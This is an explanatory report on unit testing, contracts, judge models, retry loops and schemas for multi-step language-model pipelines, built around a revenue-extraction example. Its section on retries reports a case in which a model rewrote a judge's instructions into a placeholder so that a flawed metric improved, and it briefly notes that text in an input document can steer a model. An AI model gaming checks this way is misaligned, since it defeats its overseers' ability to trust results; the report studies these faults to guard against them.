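# Unit testing and contract checking for multi-step language model pipelines

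## What is a language model pipeline, and what are tests and contracts?

A language model pipeline is a program that answers a request by calling a language model several times, with later calls using the output of earlier ones. A model call is one request to the model and its reply. Each call needs code to build the request and use the reply, and the call and this code usually make up one step. Passing one step's output to the next is called a handoff. Developers use pipelines for tasks such as customer service, report writing and software repair.

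Programmers have long checked ordinary software part by part, using assertions, types, contracts and several kinds of test. These tools were designed for parts whose behaviour is fully determined by the code, but a language model's behaviour is not. It is therefore an open question how many of them still work on a pipeline, and whether they let anyone find out afterwards what went wrong.

### A four-step example

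Suppose an analyst wants a short report on how a company's revenue changed over the past year. The company's annual filing has a table in thousands of dollars, with revenue of 480,000 for 2024 and 540,000 for 2025. A pipeline for the job could have four steps, each with one model call:

1. Extract the two revenue figures from the filing.
2. Compute the yearly change, here 12.5%. (A line of ordinary code could do this too.)
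3. Write the report from the figures and the change.
4. Review the draft, and either pass it or send it back with objections.

Suppose the extraction step misses the unit in the table's heading and returns 480,000 and 540,000 dollars. The second step still calculates growth of 12.5%, because a percentage change does not depend on the unit. The third step then writes a fluent description of a company with revenue of $540,000. If the reviewing step receives only the draft, it has nothing to compare that figure with. If the extraction step instead swapped the two years, growth of 12.5% would become a fall of 11.1%, even though every later step would again have worked correctly on what it received.

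A pipeline can have many more than four steps. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced where open-source systems send their model outputs and found chains of up to 12 handoffs from model to model. The longest chain was in STORM, a system that researches and writes articles.

### Fixed pipelines and agents

The developer of the example wrote the order of the steps into the program, so no model can change it. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (2024) calls such systems "workflows", in which models and tools follow predefined code paths. It uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. An agent with the same assignment might open a second filing, recompute the change, and finish without any review.

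*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a fixed pipeline as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges carry data and control between them. The developer defines the graph in advance, so an analysis tool can extract it from the source code. According to the paper, an agent guided only by a free-form prompt may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

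*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts a pipeline as fixed even if it has branches, local loops and prespecified retries, as long as the developer rather than the model specifies them. Fixed pipelines are less flexible than agents, and Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. A fixed order also makes auditing easier. An auditor can find a skipped review by comparing the run with the predefined graph, but with an agent the auditor must first work out which steps should have happened.

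A fixed order also gives the developer an obvious place for checks. A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop or correct an output before the next step uses it. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines such controls in 6,003 workflows that use language models on n8n, a platform where people connect applications in a visual editor. In 41.8% of them, model output could reach an outside action through workflow logic, parsing or validation. In 26.5%, it could reach one with no detected control in between, and only 2.8% had a person in control before the action. The 41.8% figure overstates how common checks are, because it includes logic that only parses a reply.

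### Assertions, types and contracts in ordinary software

The second step of the example is easy to write in ordinary code, as a function that takes the earlier value *a* and the later value *b* and returns *c* = (*b* − *a*) / *a*. This function can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

A type restricts what kind of value may go in or come out, which in this example means numbers and not text. Many programming languages check types before the program runs. Such a check won't catch a mix-up between dollars and thousands of dollars unless the programmer defines a separate type for each.

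An assertion is a condition that the program checks while it runs, with a defined response if the condition is false. A precondition is an assertion that must hold before the function starts, such as *a* > 0, since growth from zero is undefined. A postcondition is an assertion that the result must satisfy, such as *a* × (1 + *c*) = *b*, within rounding error. An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout. A useful invariant for the whole pipeline would be that every figure keeps its unit and year from extraction to report.

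In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare combined a precondition, a program and a postcondition in one formula. He wrote it as P{Q}R, where Q is the program. The usual form today is {P} C {Q}, called a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

The words "and C finishes" limit the triple to runs that finish. Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder *r* equal to *x* and a quotient *q* of 0. As long as *y* is no larger than *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. The equation *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* holds at the start and after every round, so it is an invariant. When the loop stops, *r* is also smaller than *y*, so the division is correct. If *y* is 0, the loop never stops, but the triple is still true because there is no finished run for it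 to cover.

The paper's rule of composition is its most useful part for pipelines. From {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, it follows that {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. If the first part establishes exactly what the second needs, the two together do what they should. A companion rule allows the first part to establish more than the second needs. Proving each part and checking that it establishes at least what the next part needs therefore proves the whole. Hoare contrasted this kind of proof with the common practice of trying a program on a fair range of cases and then believing that it will always work.

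Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) turned these conditions into a way of organising software. In its example, the client of a Paris courier must pay 100 francs and supply a parcel that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 metres in any dimension. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and a courier who receives a heavier parcel has no obligation to deliver it. In Eiffel, the programming language the article uses, a routine states its precondition after the word "require" and its postcondition after "ensure".

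Under the contract, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer therefore argued against duplicate checking, since each condition is one party's responsibility and the other party may rely on it. He treated checking assertions at runtime as optional, chiefly a debugging aid, and thought that developers could often leave it off for the postconditions of a library they already trusted.

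### Tests and the oracle problem

A contract applies to every run, while a test tries particular cases, usually before release. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), defines unit testing, or component testing, as the testing of individual components, and integration testing as testing that exposes defects in the interfaces and interactions between them. A unit test of the extraction step would supply a filing with known figures and compare the reply with those figures. An integration test would run extraction and calculation together, and could reveal that extraction delivers figures in thousands where calculation expects millions.

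Regression testing checks whether a change has broken anything. The testing company imbus reproduces definitions of *regression testing* from two standards. These definitions cover changes to the software and to its operational environment. Changes to the environment matter for pipelines because a provider can replace the model behind an interface while the developer's code stays the same.

All these tests need a test oracle, which is something that decides whether an output is correct. The difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and describes several sources of oracles. A tester can use a formal specification, use preconditions and postconditions in the code, derive an oracle from an earlier version of the program, or check only for obvious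 faults such as crashes. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The steps of the example differ in how nearly an oracle can meet both standards. For the calculation step, arithmetic provides an oracle that is both sound and complete. For the extraction step, a program can check that the returned figure occurs in the filing. This check is nearly complete, since a correct figure will be there in some format, but it is far from sound. It would accept 480,000 as the revenue for 2025, for example, because that figure also occurs in the filing, even though it is the wrong one. The written report has no single correct text to compare with, so either an oracle has to check properties of the text or a person has to judge it.

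### A contract for the extraction step

Written out in full, the contract of the first step could look like this.

| Part | Condition | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The filing is present, and its text includes the income statement | Code |
| Precondition | The request names the company, the item (total revenue) and both years | Code |
| Precondition | The filing belongs to that company and covers those years | Code, from the cover page |
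| Postcondition | The reply has one record for each year, or an explicit "not found" | Code |
| Postcondition | Each record states a number, a currency, a scale (such as thousands) and a year | Code |
| Postcondition | Each record quotes a passage that occurs word for word in the filing | Code, by comparing text |
| Postcondition | The number occurs in that passage | Code, once it allows for differences in format |
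| Postcondition | The scale and the year are the ones the filing gives for that number | Code if the table has a regular layout; otherwise a person or a judge model |
| Postcondition | The number is total revenue and not that of one division | A person or a judge model |

A judge model is a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion. The conditions near the bottom of the table need a judge model or a person, because checking them is about as hard as doing the extraction. The conditions that plain code can check would catch an invented number or a missing unit, but not a real number from the wrong row. The contract allows "not found" because otherwise, when a filing lacks the figure, the step could not satisfy the contract without giving a wrong answer.

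Hoare's rule of composition exposes another gap. The calculation step requires an earlier value above zero, but the extraction contract does not guarantee one. If a young company had no revenue in 2024, the extraction step would correctly return zero, which the calculation step cannot use. Under Meyer's rule, the fault lies with the caller. Here the caller is the program that connects the steps, and it needs a branch for companies without earlier revenue.

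### What changes when the step is a model call

Weng and colleagues apply the Hoare triple to language models. They define a call site as the place where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. The C of the triple becomes M(π(x)), where the program inserts its current data x into a prompt template π and the model M generates a reply. Between the precondition and postcondition, they add a third group of constraints contained in the request itself, such as instructions or a schema (a machine-readable description of the form an output must have). An instruction to state the unit belongs to this group. The model may not follow it, so the program has to check whether the reply includes the unit.

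They give three reasons why a model call differs from an ordinary routine. The first is that code does not determine the model's behaviour, so a programmer can read every line of the extraction step and still not know whether its output will keep the heading "in thousands".

Behaviour also varies between runs, so a test can pass once and fail the next time although nobody has changed anything. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that correctness for such systems is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query can produce different answers that are equally acceptable. Variation in the extraction step is an error, because there is one right answer per year, but two different drafts of the report may both be fine.

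Finally, the input can steer the model. A language model may follow a sentence in a filing as an instruction, whereas an ordinary parser treats it only as text. The company that writes the filing has an interest in what the report says.

For these reasons, Weng and colleagues conclude that the postcondition of a model call holds only where the program checks it, never by construction. Meyer's advice on trusted libraries therefore does not apply to model calls, because it is never safe to switch the checks off, however reliable the model has been. Developers had not met 63% of the constraints that the study expected at its call sites.

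The rule of composition still applies in part. Suppose a step consists of the model call followed by a gate that lets a run continue only when Q is true. Then {P} C {Q} holds for the whole step because the triple covers only runs that reach the end, which is also why Hoare's division is correct. But this works only for the parts of Q that the gate can decide. In the extraction contract, the gate can't decide whether the number came from the right row.

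### What "auditable" means

In software engineering, an audit is an independent examination. The *SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the field's accepted body of knowledge, describes an audit as an assessment of work products against specifications, standards, contractual agreements or other criteria. In this report, a pipeline is auditable if an outsider can tell from records what each step was required to do, whether it did so, and which step caused a failure.

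If the developer wrote the contract before the run, it provides the requirements for each step, and the stored check results help show whether each step met them. Finding the step at fault also requires a trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions of one run. Huo and colleagues explain that the final output is a poor substitute for a trace because a system built on language models can fail silently, whereas a conventional program often raises an error at the point of failure. An early bad decision may have visible consequences only many steps later.

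When the report gives the company's revenue as $540,000, an auditor who has only the report and the filing can see that the figure is wrong, but not whether the extraction step or the writing step dropped the scale. With the trace, the auditor can check the extraction record for the word "thousands". If the word is missing and the contract required a scale, the extraction step is at fault, and so is the gate that let the record through. If the word is missing but the contract never mentioned scale, no step broke its contract, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the contract.

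An auditable pipeline may still be wrong quite often, and even a pipeline that is nearly always right is impossible to audit if it keeps no records or nobody stated what its steps were for.

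## How can a program check the answer of a single model call?

The simplest way is to put an assertion directly after the call. When an assertion fails in ordinary software, the program usually stops, since running the same code on the same input would give the same result. A model may answer better on a second attempt, so the program can call it again before stopping. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, uses Meyer's terms to describe the check as a postcondition, but the program cannot repair the component that violated it and can only call that component again. The error message matters more than usual because it becomes part of the next request.

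### Assertions that retry

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) built this idea into DSPy, a Python framework for writing pipelines. It added two statements, Assert for conditions the pipeline must meet and Suggest for desirable ones. Each statement has a condition and an error message. The program keeps a retry count *r*, which starts at 0 and has a limit *R*.

| Result of the check | Assert | Suggest |
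|---|---|---|
| Condition true | Continue, and set *r* to 0 | Continue, and set *r* to 0 |
| Condition false, *r* < *R* | Call the model again, and add 1 to *r* | Call the model again, and add 1 to *r* |
| Condition false, *r* ≥ *R* | Stop the pipeline with an error | Log a warning, set *r* to 0 and continue |

DSPy's documentation gives a default limit of two retries, which allows three attempts. In the filing example, Assert would suit the condition that every record states a scale, and Suggest would suit a word limit on the report.

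When DSPy retries a failed call, it adds the failed output and the error message to the prompt. In the documentation's example, a step must write search queries of at most 100 characters, and its first query is too long. The second prompt includes that query in the "Past Query" field and the length rule in the "Instructions" field, and the model then writes a shorter query.

The added text is necessary when the model runs at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its replies. At that setting, repeating an unchanged prompt produces the same reply, according to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026). *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends including the location of the failure, the observed value and the expected value in the message. Plain prose with these details worked nearly as well as named fields.

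An error message can be accurate but omit the fault that matters. Verma examined 3,997 attempts by nine models to produce output in a required form. In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its reply in code-block markers, and the validator reported only that it could not read the reply. After Verma removed the markers, 48.0% of these replies were valid. Most of the others broke a length limit that the error message had not mentioned. A model that responds to such a message by removing the markers can still fail on length, which uses up a retry. The program avoids this if it strips the markers itself before checking the reply.

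### How much the retries helped

Singhvi and colleagues tested their assertions with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tasks based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one task, the model received a question and its answer and had to write multiple-choice options in JSON, a text format for structured data. Code checked that the JSON was well formed and that the correct answer was among the options, and a judge model checked that the wrong options were plausible.

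| Set-up (500 test questions) | Well-formed JSON | Correct answer included | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 30.5% |
| Retries only | 98.8% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no assertions | 100% | 92.8% | 81.7% |
| Worked examples and assertions together | 100% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

A quiz that fails either code check gets a validity score of zero, and any other quiz gets the average of the three checks. The best-known result, the rise from 30.5% to 87.2%, came from both retries and worked examples that an optimiser in DSPy had chosen for the prompt. These examples without any assertions did better than retries without examples.

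In other tasks, outputs passed more checks without becoming much better. For question answering, the share of suggestions that passed rose from 66.2% to 88.0% with retries, but correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%. For tweet writing, where hashtags were prohibited, the share of tweets without them rose from 19.8% to 67.6%, but the share faithful to the source passages fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and overall quality hardly changed. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the suggestions conflicted, so that a revision made to satisfy one undid another. The faithfulness check may also have been faulty. In the program printed in their appendix, it gives the judge model "N/A" instead of the source passages, so the judge has nothing to compare the tweet with.

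DSPy has since replaced Assert and Suggest with BestOfN and Refine, as of version 2.6, according to its *Output Refinement* guide. (The DSPy home page listed version 3.4.1 in mid-2026.) Both use a function that scores each attempt instead of a true-or-false condition, and stop when an attempt reaches a threshold or after *N* attempts. Refine also has a model write feedback between attempts, based on the previous output and the code of the scoring function.

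If no attempt reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the one with the highest score, which makes it closer to Suggest than to Assert. For example, if three attempts each produce an extraction record without a scale, all three fail, but the pipeline still receives one of them. A developer who wants the pipeline to stop in this case has to add an ordinary assertion after the module.

### Deriving assertions from a developer's edits

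Someone still has to decide what to check. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that developers already record many of their requirements when they edit prompts. A developer who sees a rambling answer adds "be concise", and later changes this to "not exceeding 100 words". Each edit suggests an assertion. The researchers sorted the edits in 19 pipelines into categories such as format, quantity, inclusion and exclusion. Their system, also called SPADE, uses GPT-4 to turn each edit into plain-language criteria and then into Python functions, some of which call a judge model with a yes-or-no question.

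This produces too many assertions, often more than 50 from a few edits, and some are useless. For a prompt that told the model to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote a function that searched the answer for phrases such as "unrelated". SPADE therefore selects a subset with the help of outputs that a developer has labelled good or bad. It uses two measures:

- Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one selected assertion rejects.
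- The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one selected assertion rejects.

An integer program selects the assertions. This is an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers, here 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". The basic version minimises the number of assertions while keeping coverage above one threshold and the false failure rate below another. It tends to drop useful assertions when the labelled outputs contain no example of the fault they catch. A second version also penalises dropping an assertion unless a selected one catches every fault the dropped one would catch. GPT-4 judges which assertions make others redundant in this way.

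Shankar, Li and colleagues tested SPADE on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each, requiring the selected assertions together to catch at least 60% of the bad outputs and reject at most 25% of the good ones. The comparison method kept every assertion that individually rejected at most 25% of the good outputs. For a pipeline that suggests outfits, it kept 67 assertions, which together rejected 88% of the good outputs. The second version of SPADE kept 40, which together rejected 22% of the good outputs and caught 62% of the bad ones.

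The paper reports 14% fewer assertions and 21% fewer false failures overall, but its per-pipeline results show that these are percentage-point differences. On average, the share of candidate assertions kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the false failure rate fell from 32% to 10%. Coverage fell from nearly 100% to 93%. These figures are probably optimistic, since the researchers measured the assertions on the same outputs that SPADE used to select them.

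### Criteria that change during grading

SPADE assumes that the developer can say which outputs are good. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people change their judgment of this as they look at outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, has the user grade some outputs, and selects the assertions that agree best with the grades. Nine practitioners used it on a pipeline that extracts well-known people and organisations from tweets.

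Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about what the rule against hashtags meant. One wanted "#Nike" left out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same function, which checked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second reading. The researchers call the change in participants' standards "criteria drift" and doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depend partly on which outputs people happen to see.

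Human input did help in a separate comparison of EvalGen with SPADE on a pipeline that writes product descriptions. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four assertions, while SPADE caught 49% with nine, and both had a false failure rate of 39%. On a medical pipeline, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs.

Criteria drift complicates auditing, which needs a contract written before the run. For example, the extraction contract requires the revenue that the filing gives for 2024. A developer may not notice that this is ambiguous until a filing gives both an original and a restated figure. The developer then has to change the contract, and an auditor has to know which version was in force when the pipeline ran. Storing dated versions of each contract with the trace would solve this.

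### Code checks and judge models

Participants in the EvalGen study wanted code to check formats, counts and required phrases, and a judge model to check vaguer criteria. They found judge models harder to trust because they could read and edit a Python function but not a model's judgment. In the filing example, code can recompute the growth rate in the report, but a judge model or a person has to decide whether the report exaggerates a 12.5% rise.

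Recent judge models are about as accurate as individual human annotators on such questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which a judge must decide whether an output satisfies one criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on unsatisfied ones. The best of 18 models scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents at work. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which came from resolving the annotators' disagreements.

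The judges made two main kinds of mistake: accepting partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. Putting four or five criteria into one request lowered every tested model's score on the coding records, often by more than ten points. A gate that uses a judge model should therefore check one criterion per request, even though this requires more calls.

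A judge's accuracy does not show whether it tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, was too strict, rejecting 15% of the correct answers and accepting only 3% of the incorrect ones. A developer has to measure both rates on labelled examples from their own pipeline, because accepting a wrong answer lets a fault through and rejecting a correct one causes a needless retry.

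Asking several judges helps less than it seems to. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by one model gave most of their benefit within three to five votes, because more votes cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. Different models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which is 1.4 for these three.

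Peng and colleagues seem to disagree, since the errors of their three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports. That is still more than chance would produce. Two judges that each err independently on 7% of cases would share only about 4% of their combined errors.

### False alarms add up

A gate with many assertions can reject good outputs even if each assertion is reliable. Suppose the extraction step has twenty assertions, and each wrongly rejects 1% of correct records, independently of the others. A correct record passes all twenty with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the gate rejects about 18% of correct records. To reduce this to 1%, each assertion would have to wrongly reject only about one in 2,000 correct records.

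This result depends on whether the assertions fail independently. The gate would stop 1% of correct runs if all twenty assertions failed on the same records, and 20% if no two failed on the same record.

Retries make a step less likely to fail because of random false alarms. If every attempt is correct and has an independent 18% chance of rejection, all three attempts are rejected in only 0.6% of runs. Retries also add calls. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that a step whose attempts pass with probability *s* needs 1/*s* calls on average, which is 1.22 calls here, even though the model is always right.

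Retries do not help when the same correct answer fails every time. In one of Verma's cases, an identifier had to begin with a letter, but the entity was a street address. The model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but broke the rule. Such false alarms can also do harm by giving the model misleading feedback. If an assertion rejects revenue growth above 100% as implausible, and a company's revenue really has tripled, the model receives feedback on each retry that its correct figure is wrong.

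### Does retrying select for the check instead of its purpose?

Someone could object that a program that retries until a check passes will find outputs that satisfy the check, whether or not they are right. How serious this is depends on how often the model is right and how often the gate lets a wrong answer through. Let *α* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *ε* the chance that a wrong one passes, and suppose that every correct one passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of wrong answers among those that pass as

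(1 − *α*)*ε* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*).

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so an output that passes on the third try is as reliable as one that passes on the first, as long as the attempts are independent. But retries change how many runs end in a wrong answer. The table shows this for a gate that lets through one wrong answer in five, with an easy filing (*α* = 0.9) and a hard one (*α* = 0.3).

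| Filing and attempts allowed | Right answer passes | Wrong answer passes | Pipeline stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Easy, up to three | 97.8% | 2.2% | under 0.1% |
| Hard, one attempt | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Hard, up to three | 56% | 26% | 18% |

Retries help with the easy filing and have almost no downside there, but for the hard filing they nearly double both the right answers and the undetected wrong ones. The gate is still worth having, because without it 70% of the answers for the hard filing would be wrong. However, the objection is correct that retries turn some visible stops into wrong answers that nobody notices.

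Feedback can make this worse because the attempts are then no longer independent. Suppose the gate rejects a record with the message "scale missing". The model may read the table's heading and add "thousands", or it may just fill in "units", which also passes. In the second case, the retry replaces a missing value, which the gate can detect, with a false one, which it can't. Refine carries a similar risk because its feedback draws on the check's code.

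*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an extreme case from a longer loop. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and a program kept the version whose ratings were closest to human ratings. The model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the program gave everything a default rating of 3. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program kept the placeholder as the best version. Two or three retries give a model far fewer chances to exploit a flawed check than this search did, but the fault is of the same kind.

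Wahi keeps judge models but doesn't let their approval override a code check that rejects an output. Wahi also keeps some test cases out of the loop and adds others that a system can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends setting a fixed limit on retries within a pipeline, stopping if the model repeats itself, and then handing the task to a stronger model or a person.

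None of this catches a wrong answer that passes the first time, because a pass ends the loop. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), some programs passed the checks during the run but failed the final tests, and neither of the two retry methods could help with those. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having a person compare a sample of accepted extraction records with the filings, without ever feeding the results back to the model. If the trace stores the number of attempts, the same sample shows whether records that needed a retry are wrong more often than records that passed the first time. Harder filings would produce some difference anyway, so the person should look for fields that were missing in the first attempt and false in the accepted one.

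## What do typed interfaces between steps guarantee?

The assertions in the previous section check a reply after the model has written it. A developer can also fix the form of the reply in advance, so that the calculation step always receives two records, each with a year and a number. Ordinary software does this with types, which let a compiler reject a program before it runs if one step's output doesn't match the input the next step expects. A schema is the nearest equivalent for a model call.

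### Schemas and constrained decoding

Developers often write schemas in JSON Schema, a language for describing the structure of JSON data. For the extraction step, a schema could require two records, each with a year, a number, a currency and a scale of "units", "thousands" or "millions".

The program can check the finished reply against the schema with another assertion. It can also use constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing an invalid reply. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before each token, the decoder works out which tokens would keep the reply valid, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.

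Suppose the model has reached the scale field and gives 60% probability to "thousands", 15% to "units" and 25% to text that the schema forbids. Once the decoder removes the forbidden text, "thousands" has 60/75, or 80%, and "units" has 20%. This makes both the right and wrong answers more likely, and eliminates the 25% of replies that a gate could have rejected. Retrying until the reply was valid would produce the same split but take more calls.

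Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. Let *Z*ₜ be the probability that the model gives to all allowed tokens together at position *t* of a valid answer *Y*. With constrained decoding, the probability of that answer rises from *P*(*Y*) to

*P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ), with one factor for each token up to the last.

No factor is greater than 1, so the constraint cannot make the right answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. The schema above doesn't allow the right answer when a filing doesn't give the revenue, because it lacks the extraction contract's "not found" option.

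Constrained decoding does not always produce valid output. In tests reported in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Decoders also differ in how much of JSON Schema they can enforce, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) measured for six frameworks. A program should therefore still validate the finished reply.

### Does a required format make the answers worse?

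Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, and found that asking for an answer in a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Constrained decoding lowered it by only another 1.6, although many researchers had blamed the decoder when several earlier studies found that models reason less well in such formats. Right answers most often turned into wrong ones when the formatted reply was much shorter or much longer than the free one, which suggests that asking for a format changes how the model works through the problem.

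The remedy is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second call, accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average than with a single formatted reply. Adding the second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that, across eleven open models, constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same, which suggests that the decoder is not the main cause of poorer results. The most consistent gains came from constraints that also excluded impossible answers, such as those of the wrong length.

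Newer closed models seem to have little trouble with formats, although less common ones can still cause problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON, with or without constrained decoding. But on mathematics problems, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points when the decoder forced it to write XML, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder and never did the calculation.

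The worst results come from very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right with only a prompt asking for JSON, but 48.0% with constrained decoding. Every entry was valid in both cases. Almost all the errors were in the meeting length, such as 180 minutes when the request asked for 30. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula above, since a decoder that removes only invalid text should hardly affect a model whose output is already valid. Something else probably changed too, such as the order in which the model filled in the fields. Developers using small models should compare both methods on their own task.

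Constrained decoding adds little correctness even when it does no harm. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of four model families on tool calls, in which a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. Two families already wrote valid calls every time, and constrained decoding changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

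### A valid reply with the wrong year

The following reply gives each year the other year's revenue, but satisfies the schema completely:

```
[
  {"year": 2024, "revenue": 540000,
   "currency": "USD", "scale": "thousands"},
  {"year": 2025, "revenue": 480000,
   "currency": "USD", "scale": "thousands"}
]
```

This mistake is easy to make because many filings put the latest year first, and a model that treats the first column as the earlier year will swap the two.

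A stricter schema would not help much. Even if the developer allowed only 2024 and 2025 as years and required one record for each, the reply would still pass. The rule that each record must quote a passage containing its number would not catch the mistake either, since both numbers are in the same row and the years are in the heading above it. Separate types for the two years would guarantee that the calculation subtracts the figure labelled 2024 from the one labelled 2025. This prevents the developer's code from mixing up the two figures, but the model assigns the labels, so they could still be wrong.

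A field that code can compare with the filing would help. If each record has to name the column its number came from, and the table has a regular layout, a program can look up that column's heading and reject the reply if the heading is wrong. The schema makes this check easier to write, but catching the error still requires comparing the reply with the filing.

### A type system for agents

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes agents and pipelines in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs consist of functions and every function has a type. A function of type τ₁ → τ₂ takes a value of type τ₁ and returns one of type τ₂. Four of the language's constructs are enough to describe the filing pipeline.

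| Construct | Rule | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Has type Str → Str, text in and text out | Each of the four steps |
| Composition | If *e*₁ has type τ₁ → τ₂ and *e*₂ has type τ₂ → τ₃, then running *e*₁ and then *e*₂ has type τ₁ → τ₃ | Extraction followed by calculation |
| Guard | Runs a step, then tests its output with a predicate *P* that a program can always decide | "The reply has one record for each year" |
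| Bounded loop | Repeats a step at most *n* times | Writing and review, until the draft passes |

The composition rule resembles Hoare's, with types in place of conditions. Liu's main theorem, type safety, states that a well-typed program either produces a value of the expected type or stops at a failed guard, which is a defined error that the developer can plan for. Liu proved the theorem with Coq, a program that checks proofs.

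The proof assumes that every model call and tool call returns a result, although real services can time out. It also covers only models at temperature zero and assumes that repeating a call always gives the same reply. Another theorem shows that a loop with limit *n* ends within *n* rounds, so a developer can calculate the maximum cost of a run in advance.

Type safety is a weak guarantee for a chain of model calls because every call has the same type. Any call can follow any other, so a pipeline that reviews a report before writing it is still well-typed, even though its steps are in the wrong order. Types distinguish the steps only when the developer adds guards, or tools that accept particular kinds of value.

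A guard tests only the output of a step. Its predicate can check that the reply contains two years, but it can compare them with the filing only if the step returns the filing as well. Loops have a similar gap because, under Liu's rules, a loop that reaches its limit returns its current value. A draft that the reviewing step has rejected three times can therefore leave the loop with the same type as an approved one, and the developer needs another guard after the loop to tell them apart.

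The theorem covers only the type of each value and the predicates that the developer wrote, so a false output can still pass, as the one with the swapped years does. Typing each step separately is also not enough to enforce a rule about the whole run, such as a rule that every figure must keep its unit from the filing to the report.

### Why an incomplete configuration may still work

Liu also used the calculus to build a lint tool, which looks for likely errors in a program without running it. The tool reads the configuration files, usually written in YAML, where developers specify an agent's model, instructions, tools and limits. It found at least one error in 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub.

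The tool reports an error when the file alone does not define a complete program. Developers often put the missing part somewhere else, so this result does not mean that 94.1% of the agents were broken. For example, 483 configurations had no tool that let the agent end its loop. In 300 of them, the framework running the agent ends the loop itself. Another 95 had a limit on the number of rounds, and only 88 had neither.
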